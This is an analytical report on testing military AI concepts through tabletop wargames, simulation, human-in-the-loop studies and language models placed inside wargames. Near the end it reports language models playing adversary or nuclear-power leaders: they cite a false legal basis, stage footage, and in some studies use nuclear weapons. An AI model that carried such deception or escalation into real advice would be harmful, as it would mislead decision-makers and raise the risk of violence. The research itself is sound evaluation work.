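*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports the procedure and results of a tabletop exercise that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran at each of five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. The consultations brought together state officials, companies, academics and civil society. Participants played officials of a state in an escalating fictional conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic warfare equipment to disrupt enemy signals, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and an upgrade to battle-management software that would advise commanders, including on the use of force.

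UNIDIR had defined ten safeguards beforehand, including regular legal reviews, independent audits, access to training and test data, and full control of maintenance by the buyer. Some could conflict with others. For instance, a supplier can hardly guarantee a system's reliability after the sale if the buyer has taken over all its maintenance. Each participant voted for three safeguards per system, and the groups then discussed the results. Later in the exercise, participants reviewed two imagined incidents, first one in which an AI system worked as intended but still caused unintended harm, then one in which it malfunctioned. The European and North American meeting ran out of time for the incident reviews.

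Like the marking-tool game, the procedure has a scenario, roles and hard choices, but Afina's account includes no opposing team and no adjudicator to decide what happened to a state that chose badly. In the procurement part, participants had to say which safeguards they would give up first when they could not have them all. A wargame with the same three systems would instead have examined how an enemy responded to them.

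Designers could use several points from the discussions. Participants wanted decision-support software to show estimates of civilian harm on the screen the commander actually sees, and they wanted terms such as "success rate" defined. Many also wanted complete control of maintenance, but admitted that this conflicted with their states' lack of engineers to do it.

The votes need to be read more cautiously. Afina converted them into percentages because the regional meetings differed in size. The table shows some of the results for the electronic warfare system.

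| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data and tests from before deployment | 20.7 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Buyer controls maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| Supplier ensures reliability | 15.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| These three together | 53.3 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 37.5 | 48.5 |
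| Independent audit | 2.2 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |

Afina reads the first three rows as a broadly shared emphasis on robustness. This holds for most regions, but the combined share for Europe and North America is below 30 percent, which is what any three of the ten safeguards would have received if participants had spread their votes evenly. The numbers of voters were also small. The published shares are consistent with as few as 24 votes for Latin America and the Caribbean and 30 for Europe and North America, which would be eight and ten people with three votes each. With so few votes, one vote would move a share by three or four points. Afina calls the figures indicative and says that they don't represent regional positions.

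One result looks more reliable. For the decision-support software, legal reviews received 16 to 19 percent of the votes in every region, whereas for electronic warfare they received 3 to 23 percent, depending on the region. Participants connected this with the software's possible direct effect on civilians. However, the result reflects the priorities of people who attend such meetings, and a different list of safeguards might have changed it.

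### RAND's experiment of 2020

The best-documented wargame about unbuilt AI systems is the one that Tarraf and colleagues ran at RAND, an American research institute. They adapted a commercial game and had a US force (Blue) fight a Russian one (Red). The new rules added two kinds of robotic combat vehicle, one remotely operated and one fully autonomous, and crewed vehicles that used AI to give their crews a better picture of the battlefield. The rules also gave the new systems weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming.

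The designers took some of the rules from the US Army's evolving plans. According to the journal version of the study (2025), Tarraf and colleagues also included vehicles that could detect, identify and engage targets without human intervention, which the Army did not then envisage. A game is an inexpensive way to examine an option that the sponsor's plans exclude.

Participants played a baseline game, a battle with remotely operated robots, and an AI game, set in the 2030s with fully autonomous ones (Keller, 2021, *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...*). Red had conventional armoured vehicles in both. Participants on both sides stopped during play to discuss what the robots could and could not do, and these discussions changed how they used the robots.

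Compared with the autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had distinct disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. For example, Keller notes that destroying the crewed vehicle that controlled the robots effectively disabled the robots too. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often, openly, as bait. Red mostly had no need to move because the game gave the forces relatively little reconnaissance and indirect fire (artillery and other weapons that hit targets out of sight).

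Participants in the discussions also thought that some of the robots' limitations would need fixing before commanders were likely to accept a system at all, while some capabilities were acceptable as they stood, provided that commanders fully understood them. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that games that bring operators and engineers together could help the Army write realistic requirements.

Two plays give little basis for judging how much of this would hold up elsewhere. If the kind of robot made no difference and Blue won half of all games in either version, Blue would still win the AI game and lose the baseline in one pair out of four. The games also differed in more than the robots' autonomy, since the participants brought experience from one game to the other and Keller sets the AI game in a later decade. Because Red could sit still, the games provide little evidence about robots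 facing an enemy who keeps moving.

The remotely operated vehicles were weak partly because the designers wrote rules that made them vulnerable to jamming. The rules did not determine that Red's players would find such weaknesses easy to exploit, or that players would use robots as bait. But a player who sacrifices a tank in a wargame does not have to account for its cost. Keller asks what happens if the robots turn out to be too valuable to lose, in which case commanders might stop using them as bait or hold them back altogether.

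### Comparable games

Few successors have been published, perhaps because armed forces classify the details. The US Army had already played a much larger game in August 2019. Breaking Defense (2019) reports that 400 people at 13 sites spent two weeks directing more than 16,000 simulated soldiers, from company to division level. The game modelled about 100 of the 150 capabilities on a wish list, including robotic combat vehicles as expendable companions to crewed tanks. A game of this size can show how a new system interacts with many others, but the contribution of any one system is far harder to work out than in RAND's two small games.

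A later U.S. Army study, *The 10x Tank Platoon*, used simulation instead of a tabletop game to test an infantry platoon with imagined robots and AI. A regression analysis linked the platoon's effectiveness to its number of armed drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), while a 30mm cannon added nothing. According to the article, such a platoon could operate over the same time and space as a present-day infantry battalion. Unlike two tabletop games, the regression can separate the effects of different capabilities, but the claim still depends on the robots and AI working as the modellers assumed.

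### The dispute over validity

Wargamers disagree about whether results like RAND's should count as evidence, and for what. Compton and colleagues hold that games exist to explore how people decide under stress, in competition and with incomplete information. On this view, games yield qualitative insights and hypotheses, and readers should not expect statistically significant forecasts from them. An article in CIMSEC, an online publication on maritime security, makes a similar point about the long-running Halsey wargames. It says the games are valuable for the list of factors they produce that most influence either side's chances, although visitors ask whether the United States wins.

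Ellison and Shepherd give this position a theoretical basis by treating a wargame as a thought experiment in which players build a mental model of the conflict and act on it. On this view, whether a decision succeeds is a poor test of its worth, especially if dice helped settle the outcome. The theory also explains why repeated plays differ, since even the same player may change her model between plays. Ellison and Shepherd accept that if a game's value lies in the players' reasoning, which observers can only infer from decisions, it is difficult to check those inferences. They call for an agreed method of doing so.

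The critics want repetition, controls and data. Compton and colleagues report complaints that their college ignores modern data science, and pressure to let computer models decide outcomes. They reply that a model's assumptions are hidden, that people tend to accept its answers without question, and that players may start trying to beat the algorithm instead of thinking about the enemy. They give no measurements of these effects, and they are defending their own department's method. A senior officer acting as umpire can be as hard to contradict as a computer. Their position is more moderate than their article's title suggests, because they would use models to work out which sensors can detect which units and to prepare the tables that umpires consult.

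Some games are already close to what the critics want. According to Goodman and colleagues, analysts who are helping to choose between a few pieces of equipment control the scenario tightly and repeat it many times. Ideally, they play it with only the equipment changed, with only the doctrine changed, and with both changed, so that they can tell which change made the difference. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes an experimental wargame that people played online, which makes it easier to recruit enough players for repetition.

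Teams can easily underestimate how many games they need to measure a new tool's effect. Suppose Blue wins 50 percent of games without the tool and 70 percent with it. A team would need about 93 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting even a jump from 50 to 90 percent would take about 20 of each, or 40 in total. Analysts can reduce these numbers by using a more detailed measure than victory, such as vehicles lost, but a game that occupies a dozen officers for two days will rarely be played 40 times.

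Counting victories has a further problem when the system has not been built. If the designers have guessed that a drone finds hidden trucks 27 percent of the time, playing a hundred games will estimate very precisely what follows from that guess, but it will not make the guess more accurate. On this point, the defenders of small games seem to be right.

Wargames and tabletop exercises provide weaker support for claims about players. "Players stop waiting for the analyst" is a claim about how often people do something, so repeating the game helps to establish it. If a single group stops waiting, the result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with only 5 percent of all such groups doing so. If eight separate groups all stop waiting, the share is probably above two-thirds. Eight short games are feasible and would provide modest evidence, at least about the kind of people who played.

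The historical record doesn't settle whether wargames can predict events. Compton and colleagues cite Admiral Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College's games before the Second World War had left nothing in the war with Japan a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was a grateful former student speaking at the college, and he left out the many things that players must have imagined but that never happened. His recollection is therefore better evidence that games widen people's expectations than that they predict.

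### Known faults and their remedies

Umpires' opinions can decide a game. An umpire who believes in the marking tool will rule generously when Blue tries to use it through smoke. Ellison and Shepherd's remedy of fixed, known rules limits this bias but shifts some of it to whoever writes the rules. A panel of umpires with different backgrounds also helps, as does a written reason for each ruling, which lets readers discount rulings they find unconvincing. Compton and colleagues count this openness to challenge as the main advantage of human adjudication, but it helps only if players feel free to object.

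**Rules that assume the answer** are the most serious fault in wargames for unbuilt AI, as the careless 90 percent rule shows. No rule can avoid assumptions altogether, but a team can vary the doubtful numbers, give Red some way to counter every strength of the tool, and report how the players behaved separately from who won. An engineer who helped write the rule for the detector should also identify any figures that no known technology could meet. Players may also discover that the rules reward something absurd and keep doing it. A facilitator who notices this should change the rule and announce the change.

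Player selection can distort a game without anyone noticing. If Blue has three experienced planners and Red has two uninterested lieutenants, the tool will seem to work. Ellison and Shepherd regard unequal commitment and experience among opponents as a pernicious flaw in games about decision-making. Running the same scenario with different players, as NATO Allied Command Transformation suggests, at least shows how much the result depends on them. But the command's preference for qualified players can exclude useful people. Junior analysts will use the marking tool, so a game played only by colonels leaves out the people most likely to know how analysts treat an alarm that is often wrong.

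**Sponsor pressure** is the hardest of these to remove, because the sponsor pays for the game and chose the question. A sponsor who has already promised the marking tool to a minister doesn't want the game to show that Red can defeat it with tractors. NATO Allied Command Transformation says that sponsors must be open to both negative and positive findings, which is sound advice but hard for the team to enforce. Its own procedure also leaves room for pressure, since a sponsor's representative may take part throughout and, in many games, the director can restrict what the opposing side does. These restrictions can legitimately keep a game on its subject, but they can also block the one Red move that would defeat the tool. A team can protect itself somewhat by agreeing in writing, before play, that Blue may lose, and by listing in the final report everything that the director did not let Red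 do.

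## Computer simulation and simulators with people in them

Few teams have the resources to play the wargame about the vehicle-marking tool 40 times. A computer model of the same hunt for hidden trucks needs no officers and can run thousands of times in an afternoon, but the team has to write down in advance everything that the drone, the trucks and the analyst might do. Simulators that put real people in front of a simulated system fall between wargames and computer models. They often give designers their first look at how users behave with an AI tool before the tool works.

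### Constructive, virtual and live simulation

Armed forces sort simulations by which parts are real.

| Kind | People | System | With the marking tool | Stage it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | A program moves the drone and the trucks and decides what the tool finds | The idea and every later stage |
| Virtual | Real | Simulated | An analyst watches synthetic video with marks on it | Mock-up and early prototype |
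| Live | Real | Real, with simulated effects | A brigade flies its drone over real trucks, and a computer decides what the artillery would have hit | Working prototype and later |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to begin with mostly constructive elements and to add virtual and live ones as the system matures. The guidebook covers systems that act physically, such as self-driving vehicles, and leaves out decision aids like the marking tool. Its reasoning still applies to decision aids, because a fault found in a computer model is cheap to fix and hurts nobody.

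The three categories leave out simulated people operating real equipment, which roughly describes an AI pilot in a real aircraft. Tests also mix the categories. The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new flight software. According to Breaking Defense, an AI fought a virtual enemy beyond visual range on some of its flights while the real aircraft was in the air.

*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) describes a later project on the same aircraft. Engineers and students at the Air Force's test pilot school trained an AI to dodge missiles by running billions of simulated missions in hours, then used an F-16 simulator to guide its development before any live flight. The account comes from a company press release, so it is better evidence of the order of testing than of how well the AI flew.

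### A constructive study, step by step

Analysts first choose a type of model. *On the Evaluation of Military Simulations* (Golling, Koch and colleagues, 2020) describes three. System dynamics models track how quantities such as fuel stocks rise and fall. Discrete-event models send items through queues and delays. Agent-based models simulate vehicles or people that each follow their own rules and interact.

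The marks waiting for the analyst to check them can be modeled as a queue. Suppose she can check 60 marks an hour and the tool sends her 50, with random variation in both. The standard formula gives an average time from mark to confirmation of 1/(60 − 50) of an hour, or 6 minutes. If the developers make the detector more sensitive, so that it sends 57 marks an hour, the average rises to 20 minutes. The analyst's workload would increase only slightly, but the trucks would have an average of 14 more minutes to drive away.

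An agent-based model fits the hunt itself better. The numbers are again invented. As in the wargame, the drone has a 0.27 chance of finding the trucks in each half-hour (0.6 that it flies over the right part of the wood, 0.5 that the trucks are visible and 0.9 that the tool marks them). The trucks stay at a site for two, three or four half-hours, each equally likely. The team wants to compare two procedures. Under the first, the artillery fires in the same half-hour that the tool marks the trucks. Under the second, it waits half an hour for the analyst to confirm. In either case it hits the trucks if they are still there.

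The program then draws random numbers between 0 and 1. In the first run, the draws keep the trucks in place for three half-hours. The first search draw is 0.41, which is above 0.27, so the drone finds nothing. The second is 0.13, so the drone finds the trucks. They are still there when the analyst confirms in the third half-hour, so both firing at once and waiting for confirmation succeed. In the second run, the trucks stay for only two half-hours and the drone finds them in the second. Firing at once hits them, but a strike that waits for confirmation hits an empty wood because the trucks have left.

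Over 10,000 runs, firing at once succeeds about 60 percent of the time and waiting about 45 percent. This model can be solved on paper, which gives 59.8 and 44.9 percent, but a model with real terrain, weather and several drones usually can't. The comparison is more precise if both procedures face the same random draws, as in the two runs above. The standard error of the 15-point difference is then about 0.4 points, against 0.7 with separate draws, which would need almost four times as many runs to match that precision.

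The team then does a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time over the range it considers plausible to see how much the result changes. The table shows the hit rate when the artillery waits for the analyst.

| Input | Low value | Hit rate | High value | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone over the right part of the wood | 0.4 | 32% | 0.8 | 56% |
| Trucks visible | 0.3 | 29% | 0.7 | 58% |
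| Tool marks visible trucks | 0.7 | 36% | 0.95 | 47% |

On these figures, the detector matters least, and the team might gain more from a better search pattern than from a better model. But that conclusion depends on the ranges. If the team thought the detector might mark as few as 30 percent of visible trucks, the hit rate could fall to 17 percent and the detector would become the most important input.

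A sensitivity analysis also covers only what is in the model. This model has no tractors, so the analyst never prevents a mistake and her only effect is to delay the guns. Firing at once will come out best whatever values the team tries. The team would have to add the farmers and their tractors before using the model to decide whether to keep the analyst.

### Sampling error and model error

Analysts can make sampling error as small as they like by running a simulation more times. If the true hit rate in a model is 50 percent, the standard error of the estimate from *n* runs is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), so halving it takes four times as many runs. The standard error is 0.05 for 100 runs and 0.005 for 10,000, so an estimate from 10,000 runs will usually be within one percentage point of the model's true rate.

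"The right answer" here means the answer that follows from the model, and the model may be wrong. The version above decides every half-hour whether the trucks are visible, but trucks under dense trees stay hidden until they move. Suppose the team changes the sensor model to draw visibility once for each site, with the same probability of 0.5. The chance of finding the trucks in the first half-hour at a site is still 0.27, but firing at once now hits 44 percent of the time instead of 60, and waiting for the analyst hits 37 percent instead of 45. Waiting therefore lowers the hit rate by 7 points instead of 15.

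If trucks do stay hidden, the first version is wrong in every run. Ten thousand runs will give 60 percent, plus or minus one percentage point, and a million will give the same wrong figure more precisely.

The same distinction applies to rare failures. Suppose 300 independent runs produce no failures. The highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.0099, or just under 1 percent. A system that failed on average once in a hundred runs would complete 300 runs without a failure only about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound, so the team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

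That calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 15 scenarios with 20 small variations of each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the system fails, the team has closer to 15 observations than 300, and the upper bound is about 18 percent. Simulating many copies of a system doesn't help either. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. Even with independent runs, the bound applies only if situations arise in the real world as often as they do in the simulation.

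Computing time can also limit the number of runs. The Department of Defense notes that some decision-making software runs properly only in real time. The trucks in the example stay for 90 minutes on average, so 10,000 real-time runs would take one computer 625 days and a hundred computers about six. Analysts sometimes reduce the computing time by fitting a fast approximate model to a sample of slow runs. The approximation adds further model error, which they have to check against runs they did not use to fit it.

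### Verification, validation and accreditation

US policy requires three checks on a simulation before testers rely on it. *Verification* establishes that the program does what its designers intended. *Validation* establishes how well the model matches the real world for its intended purpose. *Accreditation* is the formal decision that the simulation is acceptable for that purpose.

The team can verify the truck model with two simple checks. If the team sets all three probabilities to 1, the drone should find the trucks in the first half-hour of every run. With the original values, the program's results should agree with the paper solution of 59.8 and 44.9 percent.

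Validating the sensor model requires flying real drones over real trucks. Suppose an evaluation team hides trucks at 40 sites and flies four half-hour searches over each. Both versions of the model predict that 27 percent of the searches will succeed, so comparing averages can't show which version is right. But the team should find nothing in all four searches at about 11 of the 40 sites if visibility changes from one search to the next, and at about 21 if trucks hidden in one search stay hidden in the others. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to compare the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages.

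A bad model can pass a small validation trial. If the team flew only 40 searches and found the trucks 11 times, the result would match the predicted 27 percent almost exactly, but it would also be compatible with any true rate from about 16 to 43 percent.

Accreditation covers one use at a time. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2009), since replaced by *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), already required accreditation "for an intended use". A companion manual, the department's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers the tests that come before fielding. In those tests, the agency in charge sets the criteria a simulation must meet and makes its own assessment. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, must agree to the accreditation plan first.

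Because of the restriction to one use, a version of the truck model that matched live searches in summer woods might be acceptable for comparing search patterns there. It would need new evidence before anyone used it for bare winter trees, or to estimate how often the artillery would hit a farmer.

### Simulating a system that does not exist

None of this solves the problem for a conceptual system, because there is no real system to compare with the simulated one. The team can validate the terrain, the drone's flight and the trucks' movements, but the detector's 90 percent figure still comes from the tool's description. As in the wargame, a good result would only reflect that assumption.

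The circularity does less harm if the team uses the model to work out how good the detector would have to be. The Department of Defense lists this use first among its types of testing. Engineers model a hypothetical autonomous system, see what difference it would make to the mission, and derive its requirements from the result. Suppose the army wants firing at once to succeed half the time. In the first version of the truck model, a detector that marks 70 percent of visible trucks is just about enough. In the second version, where trucks under dense trees stay hidden, firing at once succeeds only 46 percent of the time even with a perfect detector. A 70 percent requirement would then be pointless, and the army would do better to look for a sensor that sees through leaves.

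This finding depends on how trucks hide, which the army can measure now with an ordinary drone and a few trucks, even if nobody has built the detector. Early validation is therefore most useful for the surroundings. For the detector itself, the team can only report how the results vary across a range of assumptions, or use figures from a similar detector that somebody has already tested. Asking experts whether the numbers look right is a weaker check, especially if they helped to write the description.

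Once software exists, the team can use it in place of the assumption. The Department of Defense recommends running the actual software inside the simulation where practical, and updating the models as the system changes. It also prefers government-owned simulations, because a developer's simulation may reflect the developer's optimism. DOT&E likewise says that testers must use live data to validate and update digital models.

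### People in the simulator

The simulated analyst in the truck model confirms every correct mark after half an hour and never gets bored. A modeller could give her a more realistic error rate, but would need a source for it. The Department of Defense mentions tools that model workload, but concedes that its models and measures of people working with autonomous systems are neither comprehensive nor mature. A *human-in-the-loop* simulator avoids this problem by using a real person. According to AcqNotes' *Simulator Types*, such simulators exercise motor control (as in flying an aircraft), decisions (such as whether to commit weapons) and communication within a team.

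The AI that participants use in a simulator can be working software, a script, or a person. A script lets the experimenters decide when the AI fails. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, took this approach. Students performed a simulated flight task that included watching gauges for certain events. The gauges were always correct. One group had only the gauges, while the other also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and was highly but not perfectly reliable.

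When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. Students with the aid also often followed a wrong recommendation, although the gauges contradicted it.

Both groups faced the same events and only one had the aid, so the comparison shows that an aid that is usually right can make people worse at noticing what it misses. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to real use. The participants were students with brief training, and professional pilots may scan the gauges out of habit, which would make the effect smaller. But people had little time to grow complacent in an hour in a laboratory, so the effect could also be larger with longer use. The 38-point gap applies only to events that the aid missed, so it does not show that the aid did harm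 overall.

For the marking tool, the same design would show analysts synthetic video in which a script marks 90 percent of the trucks. The evaluators would record how many of the unmarked trucks these analysts find and compare that with the number found by analysts without the tool. The result could then replace the constructive model's assumption that analysts never tire. The video needs validation, because if its trucks stand out from the trees more sharply than real ones do, analysts will catch misses in the simulator that they would overlook at work.

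### The Wizard of Oz method

Scripts work when the designers know in advance what the user will do. If users can ask the tool questions or give it instructions, somebody has to reply sensibly to whatever they type. In a Wizard of Oz session, a hidden person writes the replies while the user believes that the system is answering.

J. F. Kelley, who gave the method its name, described it in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984). He wanted a computer calendar that people could use by typing ordinary English. Before any language software was written, an experimenter interpreted what participants typed and made the calendar respond. Kelley then built the program's dictionaries from the words and phrases participants had used. In the next sessions, the experimenter stepped in only when the program could not answer. As the dictionaries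 grew, the experimenter stepped in less often, until the program ran alone.

In a controlled test, the finished program responded correctly to between 86 and 97 percent of requests, depending on how strictly Kelley judged them. Its users had received only a five-minute introduction to the keyboard and screen and a two-page overview. Because the software was so simple, Kelley credited the method for this performance. One program's score can't show how well another design process would have done, but the sequence does show how testing can continue as a concept becomes a prototype, since each session used whatever software existed and a person did the rest.

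A wizard for the marking tool needs strict instructions, because a competent person is likely to be too good. The instructions might include these rules:

- The wizard sees only the video that the detector would see, without the map or the radio traffic.
- A prepared list fixes which trucks the wizard leaves unmarked and which tractors the wizard marks as trucks.
- Each mark appears after a fixed delay that matches the planned software.
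- A second person notes every departure from these rules.

Afterwards the evaluators tell participants about the deception and ask whether they had guessed, because a participant who suspects a hidden colleague may be more polite about mistakes.

Planting errors at a realistic rate may produce too few to study. If an analyst sees 40 trucks in an afternoon and the tool is supposed to miss one in ten, she meets four misses, and a dozen analysts meet 48 between them, which is enough to learn something. If the tool is supposed to mislabel one vehicle in a hundred, she will probably meet none. The evaluators could plant more, but an analyst who sees a mistake every few minutes soon stops trusting the tool, and they then learn little about how she would use one that rarely errs. To study rare errors, they need longer sessions or more analysts. Otherwise, they can use the session to find confusing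 screens and missing functions, which takes fewer people, and leave error rates for the prototype.

For tools that produce text, a team can often replace much of the wizard's work with an existing language model, as Turner and colleagues did when they built their planning aid on Falcon 40B. The model makes real mistakes, though the finished product may make different ones.

### Live flights and changing software

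Simulated effects let people use real equipment without firing real shells, but live simulation is still the most expensive kind. The DOT&E annual report for 2025 says that range safety, security, cost and logistics constrain live testing, and calls for rigorously accredited simulations to supplement it. The Department of Defense says simulation complements live testing but does not replace it. It also suggests a cheaper way to flight-test software, first on small uncrewed aircraft, then on an adapted fighter such as the X-62A, and finally on the aircraft that will carry it.

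The X-62A flights give some idea of what such testing adds. The programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Breaking Defense that early flights had revealed no major problems but had shown "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He didn't say how large the differences were. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a safety system on the aircraft lets engineers change an AI agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

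This speed helps designers, but it leaves less evidence about any one version. In less than a year, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA*, the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Even 21 faultless flights of a single version would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 percent, and these flights did not all test the same version. They provided good evidence for improving the software, but any claim about its reliability would have to rest mostly on simulation.

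### The CNAS study of virtual and live testing

A main subject of *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin's CNAS study of testing for AI and autonomous systems, is how the Pentagon should combine live and virtual testing. The study recommends that the department give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which could include shared models of the environment, friendly forces and threats, so that programmes no longer build their own from scratch. For live testing, it recommends broader test safety policies. A large uncrewed system can still cause financial and operational damage if it fails, but the risk to human life differs from that in a crewed aircraft, and policies that took account of this would make testing more efficient.

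Shared tools would save money and make results easier to compare, but they could also spread one model's errors to every programme. If ten programmes use the same threat model and it underestimates how well trucks hide, all ten detectors will look better than they are. With separate models, some would be wrong in different ways, and the disagreement might alert somebody. It would be reasonable to share terrain, physics and software interfaces, which testers can validate against measurements, and to require every programme to try several versions of the threat.

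CNAS also recommends placing operators with developers early, partly because design changes cost more later. It warns that technical measures may not reflect operational performance, and that unusual tactics learned in training can hinder adoption if operators can't understand them. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports an example Wallin gave at the study's launch. DARPA's dogfighting AI behaved in novel ways in simulation, which led test pilots in a real aircraft to switch it off.

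The usual order of tests makes early contact with users difficult. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises a 2022 workshop at which Jane Pinelis, then responsible for AI assurance at the Pentagon, described four steps: tests of the algorithm on reserved data, integration with existing systems, integration with people, and operational testing. Users take part only from the third step, after the algorithm has taken shape, whereas simulators and Wizard of Oz sessions would let them take part before the first step.

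The recommendations are Wallin's policy judgements, and they rest more on engineering experience than on a comparison of programmes that did and did not follow them. For instance, the dogfighting example supports involving pilots early, but not the claim that doing so would have been cheaper overall.

At the same launch, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the services would have to get used to AI updates every few hours or days. If the truck simulation's 10,000 real-time runs take a hundred computers six days, a team that updates its detector every day cannot repeat the full study for each version. It could run a smaller standard set of scenarios after every update and save the full set for larger changes, but someone would have to decide beforehand which changes count as large.

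## Testing a working AI model inside a wargame

Once developers have a working model, a wargame's designers can put it in the game instead of writing a rule to represent it. In the marking-tool game, the designers decided beforehand that the drone would find the trucks on a roll of 5 or less, so playing the game could not test that assumption. When a working model advises Blue, the designers don't set its advice in advance, and the players have to deal with the mistakes it actually makes.

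A wargame can test a working AI model before the system around it has been built. Suppose the army wants an assistant that reads a brigade's reports and suggests where to search next, but its language model isn't connected to any military network. An umpire can type in the reports and pass the model's answers to Blue. The game then shows how officers handle this model's advice, but not how good the advice would be if real reports arrived late or garbled. Most of the cases below use language models, probably because wargames already use written orders and reports, whereas a video detector would need new footage every turn.

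The evidence depends on the model's role in the game.

| Role | What the game shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Player | The moves the model makes under this prompt, and how human opponents respond | Whether a human commander would make the same moves |
| Staff assistant | What people do with the model's advice | Whether they would decide better without it, unless similar teams play unaided |
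| Umpire | Whether the model follows the rules and rules consistently | Whether its rulings match what would happen in war |

A team also needs to decide whether the model is being tested or is part of the test equipment. If a language model plays Red in a game about the marking tool, a strange Red move may come from the language model's tendencies rather than the tool.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre tried a language model in all three roles in its first AI-enabled wargame, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, in November 2025. In the first phase, the model played a complete game alone. It kept the story coherent but made critical procedural errors. In the second, it assisted human players and was better at teaching the rules than applying them. In the third, the team gave it the rules in structured formats, and it followed them much more closely. For example, "woods make vehicles harder to find"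 might become an entry with a terrain type and a number to subtract from the die roll, which leaves less to interpret.

The Centre's announcement gives no error rates, and the third phase came after two rounds of practice, so the new format may not explain all of the improvement. The first phase is still a useful warning that players enjoying a convincing story may not notice that it has broken the rules.

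### AI players

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the prompt gave weights to Russian priorities and institutions, and penalised moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

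When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned Arctic crude exports, released staged footage of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised this style of pressure, but several found the model too logical. It made no nuclear threats, and it raised the pressure in measured steps whatever NATO did.

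Wolfe attributes much of the model's restraint to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Putin takes risks. That restraint is therefore no evidence about Russia and only weak evidence about the model. Wolfe also judges that the AI created dilemmas like those a human red team would produce. This may be true, but no human team played the same scenario for comparison.

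The model cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. Wolfe praises the model for inventing a legal framework that divided the allies, but also lists the false citation as an error. A real adversary might well bluff this way. But the model's brief rationales mostly described what a move achieved, so evaluators could not tell whether the false citation was a bluff or a mistake.

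The Marine Corps University plans a different kind of test, in which people repeatedly play against an AI built to win. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) reports that the tournament will run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. Players will fight a carrier battle and a drone-swarm scenario in commercial wargaming software. Their opponent comes from a company called Strategy Robot. According to the announcement quoted in Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (2026), the AI uses game theory to adapt its plans during play.

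The scoring rule suits a competition better than an evaluation. Each player must complete at least five games per scenario, and only the best five count. If a player's scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10 and never improve, their best five would average about 50 after five games and about 62 after twenty. To compare people with the AI, the organisers could publish every player's first five games. Later games would show whether people learn to exploit the AI's habits, which would help its designers.

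### Where escalation comes from

AI players in other games have been far less restrained than Wolfe's Russia. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, although full-scale nuclear war was rare.

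League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when they had AI players handle a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their first set-up, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

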